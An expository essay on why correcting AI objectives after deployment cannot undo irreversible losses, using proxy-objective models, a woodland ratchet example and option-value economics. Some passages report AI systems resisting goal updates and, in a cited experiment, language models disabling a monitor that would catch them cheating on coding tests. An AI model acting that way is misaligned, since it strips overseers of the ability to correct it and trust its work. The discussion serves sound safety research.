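# Irreversible losses and the limits of correcting AI objectives after the fact

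## The correction loop and what makes a loss irreversible

An artificial intelligence system pursues a proxy objective, which its designers state or it learns in training. The true objective is wider and includes everything the people it serves care about, whether or not anyone has written it down. Designers cannot list all of that, so a proxy objective leaves things out. A common answer is the correction loop, in which people deploy the system, notice what it harms, revise its objective and repair the damage. The loop works well when people can repair the damage, but much less well against an irreversible loss, which no available actor can undo at an acceptable cost within the time that matters.

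The simplest case is a household robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in a room with nothing else in it, and now a vase stands in its path. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot takes its usual route and knocks the vase over. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses this example, which comes from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues. The intact vase is an unmentioned attribute, something people value that the proxy objective leaves out. The owner hears the crash and adds a penalty for breaking things. This improves the objective, and the next day the robot walks around obstacles, but the vase is still broken.

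### The stages of the loop

The correction loop can be split into five stages, each of which can fail while the others succeed: noticing the harm, revising the objective, stopping the harmful behaviour, restoring what was lost, and compensating for whatever stays lost.

The vase's owner noticed the loss easily because a vase breaks loudly. Other losses build up slowly and out of sight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention research suggesting that a social network that optimizes its feed for clicks may gradually reduce users' longer-term engagement, a loss that the click rate does not measure.

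Revising an objective is harder than it looks because the new objective is a proxy too. A penalty for breaking things would be wrong if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients and the only quick route meant breaking the vase. A revised objective also has no effect until it is installed in the running system. For today's household robot, that takes a software update. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a much more capable system might act to keep its original reward, and that earlier theoretical work was not optimistic about designing powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate such changes.

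If all three of those stages go perfectly, the robot will break no more vases, but the owner's vase will still be broken. Revision changes what a system does next. In a mathematical model, it changes the rate at which something declines but adds nothing to the stock that remains. Getting the vase back takes separate work and resources, such as glue or a potter. Restoration brings back what was lost, while compensation supplies something else of value in its place, such as money.

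People easily overlook the difference between stopping damage and repairing it, because many damaged things recover on their own. If the robot had worn a track across the lawn, the grass would have grown back once the robot took a new route. The revision would then seem to have repaired the lawn, though it only prevented further wear.

### Popper, Collingridge and incomplete contracts

In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that social reformers should correct mistakes as they appear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he contrasted "utopian" social engineering, which remodels a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time, watches the effects and keeps adjusting. He argued that nobody can foresee the full effects of a large social change, and that when many institutions change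 at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. The effects of small reforms are easier to trace. Popper also worried that planners who silence criticism would not hear about the harm they do, which is a failure at the noticing stage of the correction loop.

Popper's method depends on a society being able to absorb its failed experiments, and people are not always good at judging this in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper himself regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while he was writing his main political works. The later collectivization of Soviet agriculture led to some 10 million deaths, which no later government could undo by reversing the policy.

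David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, took Popper's view that decision makers are always liable to error and applied it to inventions. His best-known idea is the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car was easy to redesign, but nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality.

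Collingridge thought that prediction was hopeless at the early stage, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, people must be able to discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake must cause only a little harm, which they can then remove quickly and at little expense. The second condition matters most here, because a decision can be easy to change and still fail the test if its harm remains after the change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list other parts of his advice that later writers have tended to neglect, including keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a system of a few very large ones.

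Croy objects that correctability costs money. Someone has to pay for monitoring and spare options, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said could not be predicted. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial or rare, the money was wasted. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable; Croy's example is the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy concludes that developers should keep some correctable options among the alternatives they pursue, but that not every technology has to be correctable.

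The objection is good, but it has less force against irreversible losses than against mistakes in general. A vase's owner can know that it is one of a kind without foreseeing which robot will hit it, or when. People can often say which things they could not replace long before they can say what will threaten them. That is a prediction of sorts, as Croy's argument requires, but it is much easier than forecasting the social effects of the car.

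Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought the same problem to AI through contract law and economics. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

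Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned iteration on rewards, which is the correction loop, as the AI counterpart. They frame it as a choice between releasing a system now and waiting for better information about what to reward, and the right choice depends on the size and nature of the risks of early release. If people can later undo whatever goes wrong under the first version of the rewards, releasing early carries little risk.

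The comparison fails in one respect, which is that a human worker's contract comes with implied terms. A person paid only to move boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom fill the gap. If she broke it, she would expect to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed, and this influences her before any damage happens. A robot without access to these implied terms depends on later correction for everything its designers forgot.

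### What has to come back, who can bring it back, at what cost and by when

The word "irreversible" doesn't help with decisions if it covers every loss or almost none. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can't get that afternoon back. But almost nothing is irreversible if the word means that people couldn't undo the change even with unlimited time, energy and money.

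Scientists often use "irreversible" without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 scientific articles in which "irreversible" or "reversible" was important to the argument, and found that 74.7% of them gave no definition. Some articles used the words categorically, for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction. Others used them relatively, for changes that nature might undo, but too slowly to matter to people. A reader who confuses the two meanings will misjudge what repair can achieve.

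A usable definition of irreversible loss has to settle four things, the first of which is what must be restored. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. This definition works well for a water pump but poorly for an heirloom vase, because a replacement that holds flowers equally well is not the one the family lost. Verbruggen accordingly makes substitutability one of three variables that determine how reversible a change is, along with the duration of its effects and the cost of revoking it.

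Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on who could restore what was lost. A village that loses its topsoil may be unable to rebuild it, while a national government could pay for the work. The villagers' loss is irreversible if they cannot get that government's help in practice, so the definition used here refers to available actors.

Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree that depends on cost. People can return developed land to its earlier state, sometimes at great expense and sometimes at a price no one would pay. Deciding what counts as an "acceptable cost" therefore requires judgement, and people with an interest in the answer can skew it. Buhr and colleagues observe that calling a change irreversible may amount to deciding that it costs too much to reverse. They also warn that people can claim damage is repairable to justify causing it or leaving it unrepaired.

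The last element is time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has changed how it defines irreversibility. Its fifth assessment compared how long a system takes to recover with how long it took to reach its damaged state. By that test alone, the loss of a forest that burns in a day and regrows in a century would be irreversible for everybody. The sixth assessment calls a change irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". This is better because someone has to name the period, but it also raises a question that Buhr and colleagues press: whose interest sets it? Two influential studies of climate tipping points in their sample used a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The melting of a single ice sheet can count as irreversible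 on one horizon but not on the other.

An irreversible loss can be trivial. Few people mind that a pulled wisdom tooth never grows back. On this reading, Sunstein treats irreversibility as making a harm worse only if the harm is already serious.

### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

People who worry about irreversible harm tend to have one of two things in mind, Sunstein argues, and they often fail to say which.

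One conception of irreversibility, drawn from economics, is lost flexibility. An investment is irreversible if the investor cannot recover the money, which is then a sunk cost. A bond can be resold, for example, but money spent on an advertising campaign is gone. An investor who makes an irreversible commitment gives up the chance to wait and decide with better information. The value of that chance is called option value, and it can justify paying extra for a course that leaves other courses open. On this conception, the loss that matters is the loss of choice, whatever the thing itself was like.

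American environmental law shows how people can become unlikely to reverse a decision even while it remains physically reversible. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In a 1989 case about an agency that had skipped proper study, Judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has barely started, and wrote of an instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". In the correction loop, this is a failure at the revising stage, because people notice the harm and know how to stop it but have come to depend on the system too much to want to.

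The other conception, which comes from environmental ethics, treats an irreversible loss as the loss of something unique. When a species of elephant dies out, people do not regard the loss as equivalent to any sum of money. Sunstein argues that money cannot fully make up for losing a unique good. He does not hold that such goods are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against others all the time; they will spend only so much to see their friends, for example. The US Supreme Court came close to this view in 1987, when it rejected an automatic presumption that environmental harm is irreparable but added that money damages can seldom remedy such harm adequately.

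The two conceptions call for different responses from anyone who relies on correcting AI objectives after the fact. Lost flexibility is a reason to spend something now to keep choices open, and the amount can in principle be calculated. Uniqueness provides no such figure, but it does mean that compensation, the last stage of the loop, will fall short of what people lost, which is a reason not to count on it when deciding what to put at risk.

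A rule against all irreversible changes cannot settle a choice in which every option carries some permanent loss. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed something close to this rule for ecosystems, that people should not disturb one in a way they could not later undo. Sunstein objects that precautions bring irreversible losses too. Cutting fossil fuel use means sinking capital into new plants, and if it pushes a country towards nuclear power, it brings lasting risks of another kind. Similarly, when a developer holds back a useful system, the people who would have benefited during the delay do not get that time back. The rule is still useful as a prompt to look for permanent losses before acting.

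### Grades of reversal

Even with the four elements fixed, losses fall into roughly four grades, based on what people can get back, rather than neatly into reversible and irreversible.

| Grade | What people get back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | The same thing, or one that nobody has reason to tell apart from it | Money paid into the wrong savings account, which the owner moves back |
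| Functional restoration | A different thing that does the same job | An artificial watercourse in place of a wild river |
| Compensation only | Something of value of another kind | Money for a smashed heirloom |
| Nothing | For the person who bore the loss, neither the thing nor anything in exchange | A death from air pollution |

Strict irreversibility in the ordinary sense begins at the third grade, but the boundary above it depends on who is asking. A farmer who needs the river for irrigation may be fully satisfied with the artificial channel. Someone who valued the river for its origins and history has lost it, and for that person the channel is at best compensation. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that sometimes a remedy exists but outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The developer of a system that did the damage is such an outsider, and may wrongly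 declare the repair complete when no measurement would reveal the error.

The fourth grade exists because a person must be alive to receive compensation. If pollution kills 200 people a year, a court can order payments to compensate their families, but it can't compensate the people who died.

A loss that can be reversed is also permanent for anyone who dies before the reversal. For example, a forest that people cut down and replant may take R years to return. If the population is spread evenly over the ages from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, then a share R/80 of the people alive when the forest was cut down will die before it returns (for R up to 80). That share is a quarter if the forest takes 20 years to return and three quarters if it takes 60.

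Every stage of the loop adds to R. The 60-year case could consist of ten years for people to notice the decline, five more to revise the objective and stop the felling, and 45 for the trees to grow. Instant noticing and revising would remove 15 years, but 45/80 of the population, a little over half, would still die before the trees had grown. Better monitoring and quicker updates therefore help, but they cannot shorten the time the trees need to grow.

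A slow loss also differs from a strict one in its effect on people not yet born, who will have the replanted forest but not the extinct species. This difference has no practical meaning for a woman who is 70 when the forest is felled, and a younger neighbour who lives to walk among the new trees will still have gone decades without them.

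## A model of objective revision with one resource that cannot be restored

A small mathematical model helps distinguish the effects of revising an objective from the effects of repairing the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a human who can change the world only by giving a robot an objective. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility rises with each number. The robot's proxy objective covers only some of these attributes.

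Omitting attributes from the robot's proxy does harm because resources are limited. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 rules out any state s in which every attribute is high at once. Past a certain point, the robot can raise the attributes in its proxy only by lowering the omitted ones.

In the example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. True utility is highest when all four attributes are at 5, for a total of 20. A system that fully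 maximizes the proxy sets revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the pattern is general. If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. They also give conditions under which there is no limit to how badly off the human can end up, whatever the starting point. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Both results apply to a proxy that nobody changes.

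### Reviewing the objective at intervals

The model's second half adds the correction loop. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

In the worst case, periodic review gains the human nothing. Between two reviews, the robot might raise one proxy attribute slightly while destroying a huge amount of something the proxy omits. This increases proxy utility, as the robot's objective requires. Shortening the interval doesn't help, because the model doesn't limit how much the robot can destroy in a given time. A human who wants the best guaranteed outcome must therefore switch the robot off at once and accept zero gain. This is the paper's Proposition 3, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unsatisfying and unsurprising".

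They get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning it does not destroy resources. It may still lower an attribute the proxy omits, but only when this allows a gain in the proxy. Formally, a robot reaches a state efficiently if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing every attribute by no more and at least one by less. The recommender can now cut diversity only when this lets it earn more revenue.

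With waste ruled out, the human can do well by choosing the proxy carefully. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small efficient improvements in the proxy also improve true utility, because the robot moves resources from attributes the human values less at the margin to those she values more.

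This stays true only near the starting state, since sensitivities shift as the world changes. So Proposition 4 requires the robot to move slowly enough that it cannot leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review. If the robot moves that slowly, every interval brings an improvement, and the human can keep updating the proxy until the most sensitive attributes, one more than the proxy can hold, are all equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the robot must not change the world too quickly relative to human reaction time, and must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy.

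The guarantee requires the human to know a lot. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objected that nobody can rank attributes by sensitivity without already knowing the true utility function. Someone who knew that function could simply give it to the robot. The ranking also requires knowing the constraint, meaning how each attribute trades off against the others, which is hard to learn in a complicated environment. The same referee pointed out that the results show that interaction is sufficient under these assumptions, not that it is necessary.

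Another referee restated Proposition 4 as the familiar fact that sufficiently small steps uphill take you uphill. That seems fair, and it helps explain why the result is robust, since someone who only climbs never needs to retrace a step. The difficulty starts when a step turns out to have gone downhill and needs to be retraced.

### Where the model assumes reversibility

The paper's constraint implicitly rules out irreversible loss. C(s) depends only on the present state, so any state that is feasible at the start remains feasible forever.

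The robot can also always get back to it. C increases with every attribute, so lowering an attribute never breaks the constraint. From any state, the robot could first lower whatever is too high and then raise whatever is too low, and every point along the way would be feasible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use paths of this kind in one of their proofs.

In this world, revising the objective is enough to restore what was lost, whereas the broken vase needed a potter as well as a new rule. Suppose the recommender has reduced content diversity to zero. Once the human adds diversity to the proxy, the recommender rebuilds it as part of its ordinary work, using attention it takes back from advertising.

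The ban on waste does not change this, because an efficient process can still be irreversible. A sawmill can turn an old tree into planks without wasting any wood, but no one can turn the planks back into the tree. Wasteful use can also be reversible, as when someone leaves a tap running from a tank that the next rain will refill.

### Adding a ratchet

The following example takes a two-attribute version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and adds a ratchet, a quantity that can move in only one direction. The example is not in their paper.

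A system manages ten plots of land, of which a are farmland and b are ancient woodland, so a + b = 10. People value both, and each further plot of either kind adds less than the one before it. Their utility in each period is U = ln a + ln b. The best split is five and five, where U = ln 25, or about 3.22.

The land starts at (a, b) = (2, 8), with two plots of farmland and eight of woodland, and the system's proxy counts only farmland, a. This proxy is sensible at first because sensitivity in this example is 1/a for farmland and 1/b for woodland, which gives 0.5 and 0.125. The system converts one plot of woodland to farmland per period, without waste. Utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 over the first three periods, as the land goes from (2, 8) to (5, 5). If nobody intervenes, utility then falls, slowly at first, and reaches 2.20 at (9, 1) in period seven.

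People eventually notice and replace the proxy with U itself. In a reversible world, the system can turn farmland back into woodland at one plot per period. With the ratchet, b can never rise, so the feasible set depends on history. It contains only splits with no more woodland than the smallest amount the land has ever had.

The table gives the loss, which is how far U falls short of its best value of 3.22, counted from the period after people notice.

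| Split when people notice | Total loss on the way back, if woodland can return | Loss in every later period, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | 0 | 0.04 |
| (7, 3) | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| (8, 2) | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| (9, 1) | 0.66 | 1.02 |

If people stop the system at (5, 5), the ratchet does not make them worse off, because they never want to go back. Proposition 4 describes this situation, and its guarantee of improvement still holds with the ratchet.

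The revised objective is the true one in both worlds, but their outcomes differ from (9, 1) onward. In the reversible world, the land passes through (8, 2), (7, 3) and (6, 4) on its way to (5, 5), with shortfalls of 0.45, 0.17 and 0.04. These add up to about 0.66, and there are no losses after that. With the ratchet, people lose about 1.02 in every later period. The loss in one such period exceeds the total loss during recovery in the reversible world, and over ten periods the loss is about fifteen times that total.

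The losses also grow faster the longer people wait. If people notice the error one period late, they lose 0.04 per period from then on, while letting the land change from (8, 2) to (9, 1) more than doubles a loss that was already large. One more step would remove the last woodland, and ln b has no lower limit as b approaches zero. How often people should review a system therefore depends on what it might use up. Waiting seven periods for the first review would be tolerable if the land could recover, but very bad if it could not.

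Errors on the two sides of (5, 5) are not equally serious either. Stopping at (4, 6) or at (6, 4) loses 0.04 per period, but only the first error can be corrected, by clearing one more plot.

With more than two attributes, a series of real improvements can still use up a resource that cannot be restored. Let a third kind of land, c, count in the same way, with a + b + c = 12 and the best split at (4, 4, 4). The land starts at (1, 5, 6), and the human rightly makes a the proxy. The system may take plots from either b or c, and it happens to take two from b, leaving (3, 3, 6). Utility rose at each step. If b can never recover, however, the best split anyone can now reach is (4.5, 3, 4.5), where utility is about 0.05 below the optimum in every period. The loss is small here, but prompt review could not have caught it, because utility never fell along the way. The human would have had to know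 that b could not recover.

### Mistaken values and changed values

A ratchet does harm most obviously when people notice a problem late, but it can also do harm when they review the system promptly and are wrong about what they want. Suppose they believe that farmland matters four times as much as woodland. They check every period and stop the system at (8, 2), where 4 ln a + ln b is highest. Later they realize that the two matter equally. If woodland can return, they lose a further 0.22 in total after finding the error. If it cannot, they lose 0.45 in every period from then on.

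The people in this case included both attributes in the objective but got the exchange rate between them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. In this model, if people place very little value on even one state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some such proxy will lead a powerful optimizer to that state. The paper gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction altogether.

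On the ten plots, every split that uses all the land is a state of this sort. The proxy 9 ln a + ln b, which gives weight to woodland, is highest at (9, 1).

Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how likely training is to produce one. Their optimizer also runs without reviews. Reviewers who recognized the mistake would stop the restaurant system as soon as complaints came in, but reviewers who shared it would confirm it at each review, however often they met.

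Values can also change without anyone having made a mistake. One NeurIPS referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers, reduced to a single value, could capture human preferences in general. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three main reasons for changing an AI agent's goal: its designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or the goal that people want has changed. Better design could in principle deal with the first two, but it cannot stop people from changing their minds.

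Suppose people do value farmland and woodland equally, and they stop the system at exactly (5, 5). Two generations later, their descendants care about woodland four times as much as farmland. Their ideal split is (2, 8), which is how the land was before anyone deployed the system. If woodland can return, they lose about 0.59 in total on the way there, measured on their scale of ln a + 4 ln b. If it cannot, they lose about 0.96 in every period. To prevent this, the earlier people would have had to keep more woodland than they wanted, since neither closer monitoring nor a more accurate objective would have helped.

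### How much worse than no system at all?

The shortfalls above compare each outcome with the best possible one, which can make a useful system look like a failure. At (8, 2) people lose 0.45 per period against the ideal, but U is 2.77, exactly what it was at the start, so they are no worse off in that period than if they had never deployed the system.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that, in theoretical work on AI risk generally, measuring a system against the optimum cannot separate a beneficial result from a harmful one. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get with no agent deployed. Orthogonal value is what people would get from a world whose course had nothing to do with their preferences. They illustrate orthogonal value with a player of the computer game Minecraft who has spent a long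 time building a city. If every block in the world took on a random type, the city would be gone, and anything the player wanted would be very unlikely to appear in its place.

Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In a simple grid world that Marklund and colleagues work out in full, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is at least halfway to complete catastrophe. By this definition, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, because the result is below the baseline, but the harm is hardly catastrophic, because a catastrophe undoes a large part of the benefit that past human activity has built up.

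For the ten plots, comparison with the no-agent baseline shows when the system leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, which comparison with the ideal hides. The baseline assumes that the land would have stayed at (2, 8) without the system. Over the first six periods, the system's gains over that baseline add up to about 1.80. At (9, 1), people are about 0.58 below the baseline in each period. In the reversible world, this lasts one period, then the land recovers and people stay 0.45 above the baseline. With the ratchet, it happens in every period, and by the fourth one the total losses exceed all the earlier gains. From then on, people would have been better off overall without the system, although it served them well for most of its working life.

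Marklund and colleagues measure how bad an outcome is by adding up rewards over the whole future, giving each step less weight than the one before, so permanence matters only through how long a loss lasts. With the discount factor of 0.9 that they use in the grid world, a loss that recurs forever weighs ten times as much as the same loss suffered once. For land noticed at (9, 1), the total loss is about 10.2 with the ratchet and 0.64 without it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recurring loss would weigh a hundred times as much as the single one. Discounting the future steeply can therefore make an irreversible loss look small, much as choosing a short time horizon can exclude a loss from the definition altogether.

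### Fixed objectives and agents that accept updates

Designers would need the correction loop less if they could write a safe objective once and never revise it. For a very capable agent, that would take an enormous amount of information. Fully describing even one acceptable outcome is hard, and that outcome may become unattainable, so the designers would also need to describe alternatives. If any given acceptable outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they would need to list about a million to expect one of them to be attainable. Similar outcomes can share an entry, but they also tend to become unattainable together, so grouping them may not shorten the list by much.

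If the objective is updated as the system works, people don't have to supply all of this in advance. They can react to what they see, and the agent can ask about cases it is unsure of. But it is still an open question when continual updating is enough to avert a catastrophe. The ten plots suggest one reason the answer will depend on the environment, which is that some information about what people want arrives only when the loss does. Learning theorists use the term "trap" for a state from which no later choice leads back to better ones, and an agent cannot safely learn about traps by making mistakes.

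Updating also requires an agent that lets people change its goal. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, since the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. Hudson proposes rewriting the goal to remove this reason. The agent can refuse updates freely, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking them by other means. It is rewarded for each action as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and it gets a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore does best by working as before and accepting any update that arrives through the proper channel.

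Hudson proves that, under stated assumptions, this does not reduce performance as long as no update comes, and that the agent will also let people interrupt it in the middle of an action. In a test with three language models, a monitor would shut a model down if its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass the tests, and 1% of the time when the prompt gave them the rewritten goal.

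An agent like this would remove one serious obstacle to the correction loop, because revising its objective would take only a message. However, Hudson warns that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update. If the system on the ten plots had such a goal, people who noticed the problem at (9, 1) could give it the true objective immediately. It would accept without resistance and clear no more land, and one plot of woodland would remain.

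## A wild relative of corn: the value of keeping a choice open

The people on the ten plots would have kept more woodland if they had known what they would later want. Economists can calculate how much it is worth paying to keep a choice open until people learn what they want, and one of their examples is a wild grass related to corn.

In 1977, searchers high in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco, found a form of teosinte, corn's closest wild relative. Farmers have to plant corn every year, but this grass is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, report that the area was due for development. They estimate that a perennial hybrid might save American farmers roughly $4 billion a year, based on spending of about $150 per hectare on seed and preparation across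 some 28 million hectares, but they call the figure highly conjectural.

If farmers had cleared those slopes a few years earlier, probably nobody would have noticed the loss. The correction loop would have failed at its first stage, because people do not revise an objective to account for a plant they have never heard of.

### Two planners and one tract of land

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) laid out the basic model. Arrow and Fisher had in mind a redwood forest that loggers might clear-cut, and Henry a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simpler version and applies it to the wild corn.

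A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is irreversible. In the first period, preserving the land yields a benefit of B₁(0) and developing it yields B₁(1). In the second period, the benefits are B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), where θ might be the value of a plant that grows there. The planner knows the first-period benefits from the start but learns θ only when the second period begins. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the tract or none of it.

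Now compare two planners who both preserve the land in the first period. One waits to learn θ and then picks whichever use has turned out better. The other has to settle the second period in advance, and so picks the use with the higher average benefit. Option value is the difference between what they can expect:

OV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first term is the expected maximum and the second is the maximum expectation. The difference cannot be negative, because the planner who learns θ can ignore it and do what the other planner does. She gains whenever learning θ changes her choice, and option value is zero if no possible value of θ would change it. These results do not require her to be risk-averse.

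If both planners develop the land immediately, they do equally well, because the land has only one use left when the news about θ arrives. Likewise, a revised AI objective can improve an outcome only if it arrives while there is still a choice for it to change.

A planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will therefore develop too readily. This result holds for all-or-nothing choices but not for every problem. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

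### The numbers for the wild corn

Fisher and Hanemann call their example partly realistic and partly hypothetical. They start from simplified supply and demand curves for American corn. In the best case, the wild grass leads to a new variety that farmers would begin to supply at $1.25 a bushel instead of about $1.97, a gain of $6.82 billion a year. They put the chance of any gain from the grass at 25%. Development could bring up to $7 billion, with a 90% chance of some gain.

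Future benefits average $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but the option value is still $0.328 billion. Clearing the land now is right only if the present gain from development exceeds the present gain from preservation by more than this amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it whenever that difference was positive.

Development's four-to-one advantage doesn't settle the matter, because a planner who waits can still develop in the second period and collect the same $3.111 billion on average. Waiting costs her only the first period's gain. If the two future benefits vary independently, preservation turns out to be the better use about one time in five, and in those cases it is better by about $1.7 billion on average. Multiplying that probability by that amount gives roughly the option value.

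This premium is modest, at about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development. If clearing the land would bring in an extra half a billion dollars now, the planner should clear it despite the wild corn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never meant to forbid irreversible actions. Irreversibility lowers an action's net benefit, which people then weigh against its costs as usual.

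Few studies have measured option value in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaner water in an Iowa lake suggests that option value can be large. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, equal to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These cases are too few to show how large option value typically is.

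### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Financial economists use the same term for a related quantity. In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the best an investor can do if she can wait and learn with the best she can do if she must choose now or never. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two option values were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not.

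As Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Arrow, Fisher and Henry's quantity is the value of learning, given that the planner has preserved the land. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it, given that she will learn. If clearing the wild corn's habitat would bring an extra $0.2 billion now, the Dixit-Pindyck value is the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value of $0.328 billion minus that gain, or $0.128 billion. If clearing would bring an extra $0.5 billion, waiting is a mistake and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, but the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value is still $0.328 billion. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore more convenient for deciding what to do, while the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value shows how much the information is worth.

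Impatience can also make waiting the worse choice. In Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. Starting now gains 1 on average. Waiting avoids the failures and raises the average gain to 1.5, but the gain comes a period later. Waiting is therefore better only if the planner values a gain next period at more than two thirds of the same gain now.

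### Learning that requires deployment

The model assumes that θ becomes known whether or not anyone develops the land. This is reasonable for the wild corn, because people learn what a plant is worth by studying it, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing. But an oil company may have to drill a few wells off the Californian coast to learn whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann concede to their critics that the case for some development is stronger if only development can supply the information. The amount of development needed then matters a great deal, because a few exploratory wells may reveal as much as developing a whole oil field.

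Many harms from AI systems resemble the oil more than the corn, because they appear only when people use the system. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this by making the chance of detecting a harm equal to the share of adoption. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 60% chance that it also does damage of 2, and that the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but reveals whether the system is harmful. There is a 40% chance that it is harmless and people gain 1 in the next period, a prospect worth 0.36 now. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile overall, by 0.16.

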